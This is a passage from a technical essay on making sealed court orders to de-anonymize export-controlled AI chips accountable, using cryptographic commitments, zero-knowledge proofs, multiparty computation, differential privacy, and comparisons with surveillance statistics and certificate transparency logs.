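- *Equality.* Two commitments contain the same value, for example the e-mail address that the judge approved and the one in the agency's request. To make this argument the agency needs the judge's random number, so the judge includes it in the secret order.
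- *Equality with one of many.* A commitment contains the same value as one of *N* others, without showing which. This conceals which judge approved the request, and when.

They measured the arguments on a computer with 16 processor cores:

| | Knowledge | Equality | One of 100 | One of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the argument | 287 bytes | 287 bytes | 287 bytes | 287 bytes |
| Key for checking it | 10.6 KB | 20.8 KB | 1.0 MB | 10.2 MB |
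| Time to check it | a few ms | a few ms | 40 ms | 338 ms |

Making an argument took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes. The keys for making arguments take up hundreds of megabytes, but only the parties that make arguments need to store them. Both requirements are small for a process in which the paperwork takes hours or days.

The longest text tested was 1,232 bytes, less than a page, so in practice the arguments would cover single facts and not whole orders. A court should therefore commit to each fact in an order separately. This also lets the court disclose some facts before others, or publish an order without the operator's name and still prove that the rest is genuine. An operator wrongly suspected of smuggling would probably want its name withheld.

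Someone also has to generate the keys from secret random numbers and then destroy those numbers, because anyone who keeps them can forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that the Supreme Court, the courts' administrative office and other reputable bodies generate the keys jointly, which is safe if at least one of them is honest. Foreign chip operators would want to choose one of the participants. The arguments also rely on cryptography that fails if discrete logarithms become easy to compute, whichever kind of commitment the court uses.

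AUDIT can't ensure that people post what they actually did. If an agency posts one request and sends the company another, the company can tell the judge, and the agency can report a company that posts nothing. If the two collude and both stay silent, the ledger shows nothing. Frankle and colleagues leave that case to the trial judge, who should check whether the evidence has the proper entries, but this helps only if there is a trial.

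According to MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* (2018), the team was then exploring a prototype with federal judges.

### From phone companies to trustees

In a chip system, the court that orders an opening acts as the judge, and the export-control agency acts as law enforcement. The trustees act as the company, with some differences.

The court would post a commitment for each report that an order covers, 480 a year, along with the date the seal ends. The agency would post a commitment for each request, with a cryptographic argument that the court has approved the report in it. The argument should count only orders still in force, since otherwise the agency could use an expired one. Even at two minutes per argument, 480 of them would take 16 hours of computing a year.

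The trustees' machines can check the court's commitment directly, without the zero-knowledge argument, because they need access to the report to decrypt it and the agency can also give them the court's random number. The argument is for everyone else, who would otherwise have to trust the machines. Because the machines won't decrypt without a log entry, an agency and a few corrupt trustees can't secretly skip the ledger the way AUDIT's agency and company can.

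A phone company knows its customer and can judge whether it is handing over too much. A trustee helps open one report at a time, so there is no extra data to dispute. Only the investigators learn the chip's number, and they should post a commitment to it the same day, which would stop them from giving the court a different number later.

### Secret rules and requests that go too far

An agency may want to keep its rules secret as well as its orders, such as how much suspicion it requires before asking to de-anonymize a chip. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) presents a record system that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to show the public that secret records obey secret rules. The system also prevents anyone from back-dating a record.

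A chip court could commit to its rule once and then prove that each order complies with it. This would stop the court from inventing a rule afterwards to fit an awkward case. It wouldn't show that the rule is good, because every order could comply with a bad rule, such as "open any report from a foreign-owned site". The secret rule's seal would also need an end date.

AUDIT's equality argument works if an order lists the exact reports. But an order might instead describe them, for example as all reports from within 100 km of a certain port in March, and then somebody has to check that each request fits the description. Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues designed a system around this check in *SAMPL* (2019). They criticise AUDIT for expecting companies to report misbehaving agencies, which companies may be afraid to do. They also say its proofs show knowledge of an order, not compliance with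 it. The second criticism is only partly fair, since the equality argument ties the request to the order. But none of the three arguments that Frankle and colleagues implemented covers the data the company hands over.

SAMPL puts an "Enforcer", perhaps an inspector general's office, between the agency and the company. The judge publishes an encrypted order. The judge, the agency and the company can read the part with the suspect's real identity and the evidence, while the Enforcer can read only the part with a pseudonym and the permitted dates. The Enforcer forwards the agency's request to the company if the pseudonym and dates match the order. It then checks the company's answer in the same way, without being able to read the e-mails. For 30 users and a 50-day period, the main checks took just under ten seconds on a desktop computer.

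The trustees' machines could easily do the Enforcer's job, because a chip's report states its location and date openly. A machine would refuse a report from Rotterdam under an order about Singapore, but it would accept every report from Asia under an order for "all reports from Asia", so a judge still has to keep the description narrow. SAMPL assumes that the agency and the company never deal with each other directly, which Panwar and colleagues admit is hard to guarantee. With chips, the equivalent assumption is that at least three trustees' machines follow their program.

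AUDIT and SAMPL also store orders differently. AUDIT leaves the text with the court and gives the public only a commitment to it, while SAMPL puts the encrypted text on the ledger and gives the public Pedersen commitments to the two keys. A court using SAMPL can lose the keys but not the encrypted order. However, its old orders carry the same risk of leaking later as any encrypted field in a permanent log.

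### Getting the court to disclose

A commitment stops the court from changing an order, but the court can still keep it secret forever. In the published SAMPL protocol, a watchdog group such as the American Civil Liberties Union notices that a seal has ended and asks the judge for the keys, but the judge can refuse or fail to answer. Arrowhead Center's *Scalable auditability of monitoring process using public ledgers*, the patent on SAMPL, therefore overstates the protection when it describes checks that "require unsealing of surveillance orders at the appropriate times".

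#### End dates and defaults

Because the end date of each seal is published, people can tell when an order has not been released on time. According to MIT News, if the courts decide not to release an order, that refusal becomes known. With 120 orders a year and seals of 180 days, about 60 seals would be running at any time and ten would end each month, which a journalist could track in a spreadsheet.

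A legal duty to disclose would help more, especially if disclosure were the default. In Houston, an order stayed secret until a judge acted. The court's computer could instead release the order and its random numbers on the end date unless a judge had logged an extension. The trustees' machines could also refuse requests under new orders from any court that was more than 30 days late in disclosing an old one, which would give investigators a reason to remind the clerk.

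#### Endless renewals

Repeated extensions could keep orders secret indefinitely. The American wiretap statute requires notice to the target within 90 days after the surveillance ends, but judges may postpone it for good cause. Smith reports that in practice the 90-day maximum became a minimum and judges routinely granted further postponements. In a chip system, the log entry for each extension should include a commitment to the reasons, and perhaps a different judge should decide any extension after the second. If judges extended every seal forever, there would be 600 active seals after five years instead of 60, and no disclosures, which outsiders could see without reading the orders.

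#### Lost random numbers

If the court loses *r*, it can publish the order but can't prove that the text is the one it committed to. If courts were excused for such losses, they would be tempted to discard the random numbers for their most embarrassing orders. Keeping copies of the random numbers elsewhere would prevent this.

A good way to do this is the scheme in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1991), which splits a secret into shares, much as the trustees split the opening key, and lets each person check their own share without talking to the others. The court could encrypt the order and its random numbers, give the encrypted file to five archives, and split the key among them so that any three can rebuild it. Because each archive can check its share, the court couldn't hand out worthless shares and blame the archives later. The five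 trustees probably shouldn't also serve as the archives, because three corrupt trustees could then read the sealed orders as well.

#### Empty documents

An argument of knowledge shows that the court knows what it committed to, but a commitment to a blank page would also pass. The trustees' machines can require a judge's signature, a report and an end date, so a completely blank order wouldn't open anything. The machines can't check whether the stated reason makes sense, and it might say only "Necessary for national security." With only 120 orders a year, an independent inspector cleared to read sealed orders could read them all.

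A court could also commit to several versions of the same order and later disclose the one that looks best. To prevent this, the court should have to open every commitment it posted, including any it says were clerical errors.

#### Timed release

Cryptography can also force disclosure after a set time, whether or not the court cooperates. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed one method, the *time-lock puzzle*, in 1996. The court encrypts the order with a key that anyone can recover by repeatedly squaring a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The court knows the prime factors of *n*, which let it make the puzzle without doing all the squarings.

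The timing of a time-lock puzzle is unreliable because it depends on how fast future computers are. In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle meant to last about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing.

A network of servers can control the opening date more accurately. The servers jointly sign each date when it arrives, and the court can lock a file so that only the signature for a chosen future date will open it. If enough of the servers collude, they can open the file early. A large quantum computer could also open files early, whichever method locked them.

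Neither method lets the court extend the seal once the locked order is public, even if investigators are about to make an arrest. Timed release would therefore suit an outer limit of perhaps five years better than the ordinary 180-day seal. The court would also have to prove in zero knowledge that the locked file contains the order it committed to, since it could otherwise lock a blank file.

### What a single entry gives away

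Even a perfectly hiding commitment appears with a date and usually a few other facts. Frankle and colleagues warn that a careful criminal could watch for these. Their setting has millions of possible targets, while the chip system has only 200 operators. If the cover sheet names a country where four operators have chips, each can infer that there is about a one-in-four chance the entry concerns it.

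Smith's eight fields would not all be equally dangerous in a chip log:

| Field on the cover sheet | Equivalent for a chip order | What it could reveal during the seal |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Customs, export control or an intelligence service | Little, unless each office covers one region |
| Legal authority | The clause that allows the opening | Little |
| Relief sought | The number of reports to open | A smuggler who moved 12 chips would notice an order for 12 reports |
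| Type of crime | Illegal export, theft or a false location | More if some types are rare |
| Recipient | Always the trustees | Nothing |
| Length of the seal | The end date | The date of the order, if all seals are equally long |
| Delay of notice | The same as the seal | Nothing more |
| Related cases | Links to earlier orders | That an investigation is growing |

The timing of a log entry can by itself give a smuggler information. Suppose a smuggled chip reports from a forbidden country on Monday, and a new order appears in the log by Wednesday. If orders arrive independently at a rate of 120 a year, at least one appears in 48% of all two-day periods anyway. If the smuggler had put the risk of an investigation at 5% and expected any investigation to produce an order within two days, the new entry should raise that estimate to about 10%. If the entry also correctly named the chip's region,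 out of ten equally busy ones, the estimate should rise to 45%. An empty log on Wednesday would be even more useful to the smuggler, who would conclude that nobody had noticed.

A foreign state could run an experiment by moving a chip to a forbidden place on ten separate occasions and looking for new orders in the two days after each move. The chance of orders following all ten moves by coincidence would be less than one in a thousand. If orders did follow all ten, the state would have learned that investigators notice such moves and how fast they react.

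#### Batches and dummy entries

Publishing entries in monthly batches would prevent this, because every batch would contain about ten orders. But investigators can't wait a month for the trustees, so the log keeper would have to add each entry immediately, have the witnesses countersign it, and withhold it from the public until the end of the month. A sudden rise in orders could then go unnoticed for weeks, and the operators couldn't run their own witnesses, because they would see the log grow.

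Dummy entries avoid the delay. The court could post exactly one order entry a day, 365 a year, of which about 245 would be commitments to the word "dummy". If it issued two orders on one day, the second would wait until the next day, with some exception for emergencies. The requests would need similar padding, at perhaps five a day. A dummy can't authorize an opening, because it names no report for the trustees' machines to check. The court would have to reveal the dummies when their seals ended, like any other entry. Since commitments are binding, it couldn't pass off a real order as a dummy.

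Until then, the public would know only that the court had issued at most 365 orders. If the number rose from 120 to 300 a year, outsiders could not tell from the log for six months. The courts could still publish jointly computed totals, which AUDIT also provides for. Extensions cause a further problem because only real orders need them. An extension would mark an entry as real unless the court also extended some of the dummies. But then outsiders could no longer detect endless renewals by counting the seals still running, and the five-year limit would have to prevent them instead.

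#### Vaguer cover sheets

The court could also publish less about each order by rounding the end dates of the seals. All the seals due to end in a quarter would end on its last day, so the court would release about 30 orders together. The main drawback is that an order could stay secret for up to three months longer.

Concealing the judge's identity has a greater drawback. Frankle and colleagues suggest that a higher court could post the commitments, or that judges could use group signatures, as the chips do. This would protect an investigation in a district with few operators, but it would also hide the practice Smith complained of, where the government waits for a more agreeable judge.

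With a separate commitment for each detail of an order, the court could name the judge after 90 days but withhold the region and the number of reports until the seal ends. After 90 days, the judge's name would be of little use to a smuggler, but a monitor could use the names to see whether one judge had approved 100 of the year's 120 orders.

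## Counting openings without exposing investigations

Published totals could show how often officials de-anonymize chips without describing any case, so journalists wouldn't have to wait for every seal to end. But one year produces several totals, and a press office could truthfully publish whichever looked best. In the invented system, the trustees act on 120 orders, open 480 reports and identify 150 chips in a year.

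### Orders, reports and chips

American surveillance statistics have the same problem. The FBI can demand certain records from companies without a judge's approval by sending a *national security letter*. In 2025 it issued 8,865 letters containing 29,203 requests, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) breaks down the same requests by person, and its figures add up to 7,471 people. Even that may be too high, because the FBI counts someone twice if two letters spell the name differently.

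Each unit is sensitive to a different kind of misuse:

| Unit | Normal year | What a rise could show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 120 | A court has become more permissive | One order that covers thousands of reports |
| Reports opened | 480 | Opening in bulk, or following chips day by day | Whether many chips or only a few sent the reports |
| Chips identified | 150 | A sweep across many chips | A year of daily tracking of one chip |
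| Operators affected | perhaps 40 | Interest in the whole industry | A campaign against one company |

Suppose investigators follow one extra chip for a year and open all 365 of its daily reports. The number of opened reports rises from 480 to 845, while the number of chips rises from 150 to 151. If they instead open one report from each of 365 extra chips, the number of opened reports still rises to 845, but the number of chips rises to 515. A reader needs both figures to tell the two cases apart.

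Bulk opening is easiest to hide in a count of orders. If a judge signs a single order to open every report sent on a certain day from a region with 50,000 chips, the yearly total rises from 120 orders to 121, while the number of reports the trustees open rises from 480 to 50,480.

In the official figures too, a few orders can cover many people. One American law lets the government obtain business records for intelligence purposes with a court order. ODNI reports that the number of these orders fell from eight in 2024 to three in 2025, while the number of phone numbers, e-mail addresses and similar identifiers in the records rose from 63,260 to 268,369, or from about 7,900 per order to 89,000. Most of these presumably belonged to people who had been in contact with a target, since the count includes contacts. Under Section 702, which covers foreigners abroad, the court issued three orders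 in 2025, one of them a refusal. The other two approved whole categories of surveillance, and the agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets that year.

A large rise in the count doesn't always mean misuse, though. The closest official equivalent to opening a chip report is *unmasking*. The National Security Agency (NSA) usually replaces an American's name in an intelligence report with a phrase such as "a U.S. person", and other agencies can ask for the name. In reports that drew on Section 702, the NSA unmasked 12,873 identities on request in 2024 and 24,487 in 2025. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers and American infrastructure. The chip system is so small that one stolen shipment of 200 chips could more than double the yearly count. Officials should be able to explain such a jump in a footnote, and readers should be able to check the explanation once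 the seals end.

Chips are easier to count than people because each chip has exactly one number. Operators are harder to count because a company with subsidiaries in three countries could be one operator or three. The rules should settle this before anyone has a reason to prefer one answer.

### Refusals, emergencies and extensions

A court that approves every application may be careless, or investigators may be bringing it only good cases. The number of refusals doesn't show which is true, partly because it depends on when the counting starts. In 2025 the American foreign intelligence court received 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, according to court figures that the U.S. Department of Justice quotes. The department's own count starts from the final versions that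 the government filed after hearing the court's objections. The court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, modifying eight of them.

Britain's figures have the same gap. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from the office that authorizes and inspects British surveillance, lists 320,539 decisions on requests for communications data, such as who called whom. The office rejected 65 requests and sent 29,129 back to be rewritten. Someone who saw only the 65 rejections would think that nobody was checking the requests. A chip court should therefore count applications when investigators first submit them, and list separately the ones it changed, returned or refused and the ones investigators withdrew.

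Emergency openings should be counted separately because they happen before a judge has approved them. The published figures should include the total and the number a judge later declined to approve. In Britain, 565 of 3,028 warrants for hacking into particular devices were urgent in 2024, compared with 264 of 3,058 warrants for intercepting particular people's messages. IPCO also says that a growing number of requests for communications data carried a priority grade meant only for urgent needs. If the urgent share of chip openings rose from 5% to 20%, the most likely reason would be that investigators had found the urgent route more convenient.

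The number of seals in force, normally about 60, shows whether courts keep extending them. The surveillance itself can also be extended, and publishers count those extensions differently. According to U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, judges authorized 1,735 wiretaps and 1,242 extensions. One federal wiretap in California began with an ordinary 30-day order and was extended ten times, running for 330 days in total, yet it counts as one wiretap. ODNI instead counts each renewal as a new order. Either rule works if the publisher states it and applies it consistently.

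### Adding up numbers that stay private

Several courts, perhaps in different countries, may issue orders for the same chip system and may not want to tell one another how many they have issued. They can still compute a joint total by *multiparty computation*, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing one another their private data and is simple for sums.

Suppose courts A, B and C issued 11, 4 and 15 orders in a quarter. Each court splits its number into three *shares* and sends one to each of three servers under separate control. Court A picks 62 and 85 at random. It then chooses 64 as the third share, because 62 + 85 + 64 = 211, and the last two digits are its real number, 11. The other courts do the same:

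| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 62 | 85 | 64 | 11 |
| Court B | 37 | 18 | 49 | 4 |
| Court C | 90 | 71 | 54 | 15 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 89 | 74 | 67 | 30 |

Each server adds up its column and publishes the last two digits of the sum. Anyone can add 89, 74 and 67 to get 230, whose last two digits give the total of 30 orders. All three servers would have to collude to work out Court A's number. If only servers 1 and 2 pool their shares, 62 and 85, the number could still be anything from 0 to 99, depending on the third share.

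The method doesn't hide anything that can be worked out from the total. With only two courts, each could subtract its own number from the total to find the other's. With three, any two could combine their numbers and find the third's the same way.

#### AUDIT's speed tests

AUDIT, the system that Frankle and colleagues designed for sealed surveillance orders, computes totals in this way for about 900 federal judges. They first tried a simple library called WebMPC. An "analyst" gives each judge a random number to add to the real one, a "facilitator" adds up the disguised numbers, and the analyst subtracts the random numbers from the total. This took just under 75 seconds for 400 parties and would take about three minutes for the whole judiciary. Judges can submit their numbers and go offline, but the analyst and the facilitator could work out every judge's number if they colluded.

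They then used a more general library, Jiff, in two arrangements. In the *flat* one, every judge takes part in the whole computation. With 300 judges, they exchange nearly 90,000 shares, and a sum took about eight minutes. The computation stops if any judge loses the connection. In the *hierarchical* one, each judge splits their number into twelve shares, sends one to each of the twelve regional appeals courts, and can then disconnect while the courts finish the computation. A sum over 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds, and the judges' numbers stay secret as long as at least one of the twelve courts is honest.

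The real times would be somewhat longer. Frankle and colleagues ran all the parties on one computer, so no data crossed the internet, and they started timing the hierarchical version only after the appeals courts had their shares. But a few extra minutes don't matter for a number published once a quarter, and a chip system would have far fewer courts.

*Threshold* queries, which count how many values exceed a limit, are slower. An example is how many judges issued more than ten orders for Google's data. The hierarchical version handled nearly 250 judges in about the time that the flat version needed for 35, and the larger tests took tens of minutes. For chips, the best threshold query might be how many operators had more than ten chips identified. The result would expose a campaign against one company without naming the company. The courts would add up their figures for each of the 200 operators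 in secret and compare each sum with ten. Frankle and colleagues tested about as many judges.

#### What a joint total can get wrong

If two courts identify the same chip, adding their totals counts it twice. Courts that had identified 60, 52 and 43 chips would publish 155 even if they had identified only 150 different chips. Protocols can count distinct items, but they are more complicated than addition. Double counting also happens without cryptography. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) announced just under 360,000 authorizations for 2023. Seven months later, the next annual report corrected the figure to 337,615, after the office found likely double counting in the returns from public bodies.

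The computation also doesn't verify the courts' inputs, so a court could enter 4 instead of 40 without being noticed. Misreporting would be riskier if each court first published a Pedersen commitment to its number. Multiplying these commitments gives a commitment to the total, so a court couldn't commit to 40 and contribute 4. It could still commit to 4, but an inspector who later found 40 orders in its files would have evidence that it had misreported.

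### Publishing data that readers can recount

Readers have to trust an auditor's total unless they can see the data behind it. VAMS, an access log that Hicks and colleagues designed, lets readers recompute the statistics from a disguised copy of the records.

To let anyone count the openings that share a single fact, the auditor publishes each fact separately. Suppose each of the 480 openings records whether it was an emergency and whether the chip was abroad. The auditor publishes 480 answers to the first question and 480 answers to the second, without showing which answers come from the same opening.

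This loses the combinations, such as how many emergencies involved a chip abroad. For these, VAMS uses a method called *MultiBallot*, which Hicks and colleagues adapted from a paper voting scheme by Ronald Rivest. The auditor turns each record into 2*k* + 1 shares. For every fact, *k* + 1 of the shares contain the true answer and *k* contain the false one. With *k* = 1, an emergency opening of a chip that was not abroad might become:

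| | Emergency | Chip abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Share 1 | yes | no |
| Share 2 | no | no |
| Share 3 | yes | yes |

Two of the three shares record the emergency correctly, and two record the location correctly. The auditor mixes the shares from all the records and publishes them.

Readers can correct for the false answers by subtracting the number of openings from the number of "yes" shares. If 36 of the 480 openings were emergencies, these contribute two "yes" shares each and the other 444 contribute one each, for a total of 516. Subtracting 480 gives 36. This method gives an exact count for a single fact but only an estimate for combinations of facts, because the number of shares with two particular answers depends partly on chance.

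In tests on a million records, Hicks and colleagues found errors below 2% for pairs of facts that occurred together in about 11% of the records, and larger errors for rarer pairs. The method suits the hundreds of thousands of requests that British police make for communications data, but not a log of 480 openings. With three shares per record, the estimated count for a pair of facts has a standard deviation of about √(2 × 480), or 31. If 20 emergencies involved a chip abroad, readers could easily get an answer of zero or 50. The chip system would do better to publish single facts in pieces and have the courts compute a few combinations jointly.

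MultiBallot also limits how much each record can contain, since a reader might otherwise reassemble the shares. For 100 records split into three shares each, Hicks and colleagues put the safe limit at six yes-or-no facts per record if an attacker already knows one of a record's shares, and at two facts if the attacker knows two shares.

To stop an auditor from inventing data, VAMS derives each share's label from the label of its log entry. People can then find their own shares and check that the right number are true. A chip operator could do this only after the seal ends. Meanwhile, anyone can check that there are three times as many shares as log entries, so an auditor can't leave out or add records undetected.

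### Hiding small numbers

An exact total can alert a smuggler, just as a single log entry can, if it is small or published often. Frankle and colleagues warn against publishing too frequently. Readers can also use subtraction to find a figure that was withheld. If the courts publish a total of 30 orders and separate figures for nine of ten regions that add up to 28, anyone can work out that the tenth region had two.

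Giving only a vague official total of requests would protect nothing in the basic log, because readers can count all 480 themselves. Disguise helps with numbers that readers can't get from the log, such as the numbers of chips, operators and regions. If dummy entries pad the log, it also helps with the numbers of orders and requests.

#### Bands and longer periods

A publisher can replace a number with a range. Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, American companies that receive secret national-security demands may publish how many they received only in bands. They can report every six months in bands of 1,000, 500 or 250, or once a year in bands of 100. To use the narrower bands, they must combine different kinds of demand. The lowest band always starts at zero, so a company that received no demands can only report "0–99" or a wider band, the same as a company that received 99.

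These bands would be too wide for chips. Investigators identify about 75 chips in a normal half-year, which falls in the band 0–249, so the number could triple without leaving the band. Yearly bands of 100 are better, but a rise from 150 chips to 199 would still go unnoticed. The edges of the bands also cause false alarms, because a rise from 199 to 200 looks the same as a rise from 101 to 299.

Agencies of the same government don't always agree on whether a band is necessary. In April 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice told Congress that between 500 and 999 people had been targeted for electronic surveillance under individual court orders, and that between zero and 499 of them were "United States persons", which includes citizens and permanent residents. The same month, ODNI published estimates of 606 targets and 49 United States persons for a slightly broader group of orders.

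Publishing counts over longer periods loses less information than publishing them in bands. A yearly count of 150 chips, published six months after the year ends, is exact and reveals little about any one investigation. However, if officials begin opening reports in bulk in January, the public won't find out for 18 months.

#### Random noise

The more mathematical approach is *differential privacy*. The publisher adds a random number to the count, chosen so that including or leaving out any one order changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. If a smuggler thought the chance of an investigation was 5%, and an investigation would add one order, the published count would raise that estimate to 8% at most.

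The noise usually follows a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Its scale is *b* = Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one order can change the count, and its standard deviation is √2 × *b*.

For the number of orders, Δ is 1, so *b* is 2 and the standard deviation is about 3. If the true count is 30 orders a quarter, the published figure would usually be between 25 and 35. A reader would still notice if the true count doubled.

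The number of identified chips needs more noise because one order can cover several chips. If the rules allow up to 20 chips per order, Δ is 20, *b* is 40, and the noise's standard deviation is about 57. The true count is about 38 a quarter, so the published number would be negative in roughly one in five quarters. Nobody could tell from the statistic if investigators doubled the number of chips they identified.

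Counting each order as at most three chips, whatever it really covers, would reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 8.5, but it would also hide the bulk orders that the count is supposed to expose. A rule that no order may cover more than three chips would avoid this undercounting, but an investigator with 20 suspicious chips would then need seven orders. The noise would hide any one of these orders but not the whole investigation.

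Every further statistic about the same orders weakens the protection that noise provides, so four statistics at ε = 0.5 together allow probabilities to differ by a factor of up to about 7.4. Hicks and colleagues also point out that an analyst can skew the results, by accident or on purpose, by drawing the noise from the wrong distribution. An official who dislikes a count of 45 could publish 36 and attribute the difference to the noise. The courts should therefore generate the noise jointly, so that none of them can choose it, and disclose it when the seals end.

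A chip system could reasonably use noise for the quarterly number of orders. For chips, a late but exact yearly figure seems much better.

### Official statistics as models

American wiretap statistics, companies' reports and the British commissioner's report take different approaches to the same problem:

| | US Wiretap Report | US companies' bands | UK commissioner's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the numbers | Judges and prosecutors, separately | Each company | Public authorities, plus the commissioner's own records |
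| Main unit | Wiretaps that ended during the year | Demands received and accounts targeted | Warrants and authorizations |
| Latest total | 1,735 for 2025 | Differs by company | 363,656 for 2024 |
| Precision | Exact | Bands of 100 to 1,000 | Exact, with some intelligence figures left out |
| Check on the numbers | Comparing judges' returns with prosecutors' | Almost none from outside | Inspectors who can read the files |

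The Wiretap Report is the best model for detail. It breaks the figures down by district, crime, length and cost, and lists the arrests and convictions that followed. This carries little risk because the report covers only wiretaps that have ended. A chip court could likewise report in full on orders whose seals have ended and give only totals for the rest.

Its other strength is that judges and prosecutors both report on the same wiretaps. In 2025 judges reported 329 wiretaps for which the courts' administrative office received no matching report from a prosecutor. Some prosecutors may have been protecting a current investigation, and some were late. Prosecutors' reports alone would have missed nearly a fifth of the 1,735 wiretaps counted that year. The office also leaves out any report that fails its quality checks, so the true number may be higher.

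Even an exact count can mislead. The judiciary's summary, *2025 Wiretap Report* (U.S. Courts, June 2026), reports a 24% fall in wiretaps. Much of the fall came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, whose count dropped from 1,157 to 416. The agency said that clearing a historic backlog of cases in 2024 had inflated that year's figure.

The British report counts almost everything, but its headline number combines very different kinds of authorization. About 95% of the 363,656 authorizations were for communications data, where one authorization can cover several items. Police and other bodies outside the intelligence agencies obtained around 1.4 million items in 2024. The report's figures for each power are more useful, because they include refusals, urgent cases and cases involving sensitive professions. The report also distinguishes figures from the office's own system from those based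 on returns from outside bodies, which vary in quality.

Company bands are the weakest statistics of the three, but they come from a source outside the government. The trustees could be that source for chips. If each trustee published its own count of openings, officials couldn't understate the total without the trustees' help.

### Checking a count against the log

A public log lets readers check the officials' count. If the export-control agency announces 480 openings for the year and the log has 520 requests, either the trustees refused 40 of them or the agency's count is wrong. If the log is padded with dummy entries, readers can't make this check until the court discloses which entries are dummies.

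Readers can check the number of orders as seals end. Suppose the court announces in January that it issued 120 orders last year. By July, most of the seals have ended, and a reader can count the disclosed orders and add those under an extended seal. If the total is 131, the court has to explain the extra eleven. Its commitments prevent it from merging orders afterwards to make the total fit.

Counting the chips takes longer. Investigators post a commitment to each chip number they learn, but two commitments to the same number look unrelated. Until the seals end, 480 openings could involve anywhere from one to 480 chips. An inspector with access to the files could confirm the figure of 150 chips earlier. A zero-knowledge proof could too, but it would require more software.

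Some counts can't be checked against the log unless the rules change what goes into it. If investigators log a request only after a judge approves it, the log won't show refused applications. Requiring an entry for every application would fix this and would also show when investigators took a rejected case to a second judge. The log can confirm that 36 requests were labeled as emergencies, but not whether those labels were accurate.

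Counts based on the log miss any openings that bypassed it. The trustees' machines offer a partial check, because each opening takes three partial decryptions. In a normal year, the five machines should produce 1,440 partial decryptions in total. If each machine keeps a counter that can only go up and signs its value every month, readers can compare the sum with three times the number of log entries. A sum of 1,500 would mean 60 extra decryptions, enough for 20 secret openings, though repeated attempts after network failures could also explain them. The counters miss any decryption made outside the machines with stolen or copied key shares.

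## Who reads the records and what follows from a finding

Finding 20 openings that the log doesn't account for leads to a penalty only if someone reads the record, recognises that something is wrong, proves it to others, and reaches a body that can punish the people responsible. If each of these four steps succeeded half the time, one misuse in sixteen would lead to a penalty. Better cryptography mostly helps with the proof, so even perfect cryptography would only raise that to one in eight.

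### Who could act on a chip entry

Different readers of a chip log could take different steps:

| Reader | What they could recognise | What they could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | A false reason for identifying their own chip | Complain to the court or sue |
| Trade bodies | The same weak reason in several members' notices | Pay for a test case |
| Journalists | Overdue seals, sudden rises, copied wording | Embarrass the agency |
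| Foreign governments | Orders concentrated on their own companies | Protest, or stop chips on their territory from reporting |
| Courts | Forged orders and false statements under oath | Refuse further orders, punish the liar |
| Legislators | Totals far above what officials had promised | Hold hearings, cut the budget, change the law |
| Trustees | Requests that cover too much | Stop decrypting |

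While a record is sealed, only the courts and perhaps the trustees can read more than commitments and a few general facts. Operators learn the most once the seal ends, but few would see many notices. If investigators identify chips from 40 operators a year, the average operator receives a notice once every five years and may not know what a normal one looks like. A trade body that collected its members' notices could see, for example, that one investigator had used the same paragraph about an unnamed informant against six companies.

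### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Web certificate logs are the longest-running test of whether anyone reads a public log. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. The logs were a response to that attack, and they rely on website owners to look for certificates they never requested.

The American company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to find websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Fina says it was testing its systems and somebody entered the wrong address. It revoked five of the certificates within 33 minutes but left others valid for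 weeks, and it kept issuing new ones. Nobody raised a public alarm until 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate.

Cloudflare was well placed to read the logs, since it runs certificate logs itself and offers customers a service that warns them about unexpected certificates. But the service did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. It also produced too many warnings for staff to check by hand, so they hadn't switched it on for all of Cloudflare's own domains. When outsiders reported the certificates privately on 2 and 3 September, staff misjudged both reports. The right team noticed only when a report appeared on a public mailing list. The same day, Zhang (2025) told a Mozilla list in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid.

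The response took less than a day. Cloudflare alerted Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, at 12:16 on 3 September. Microsoft replied at 21:27 that it was blocking the certificates, and Fina had revoked them all by the next morning. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used them in an attack.

Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky, because most programs that use its service would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had kept them out of the logs. The trustees' machines would refuse unlogged requests, so discovery wouldn't depend on this luck. A chip log is also small enough to avoid the flood of warnings. But a chip monitor could repeat Cloudflare's first mistake by building an alarm for the usual kind of entry and missing an unusual one.

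### Why browser makers can punish so quickly

Each maker of a browser or operating system keeps a list of the certificate authorities it trusts, and can change the list with a software update, without a court or a new law. One large browser can act effectively on its own, because website owners won't buy certificates that Chrome rejects, even if every other browser accepts them.

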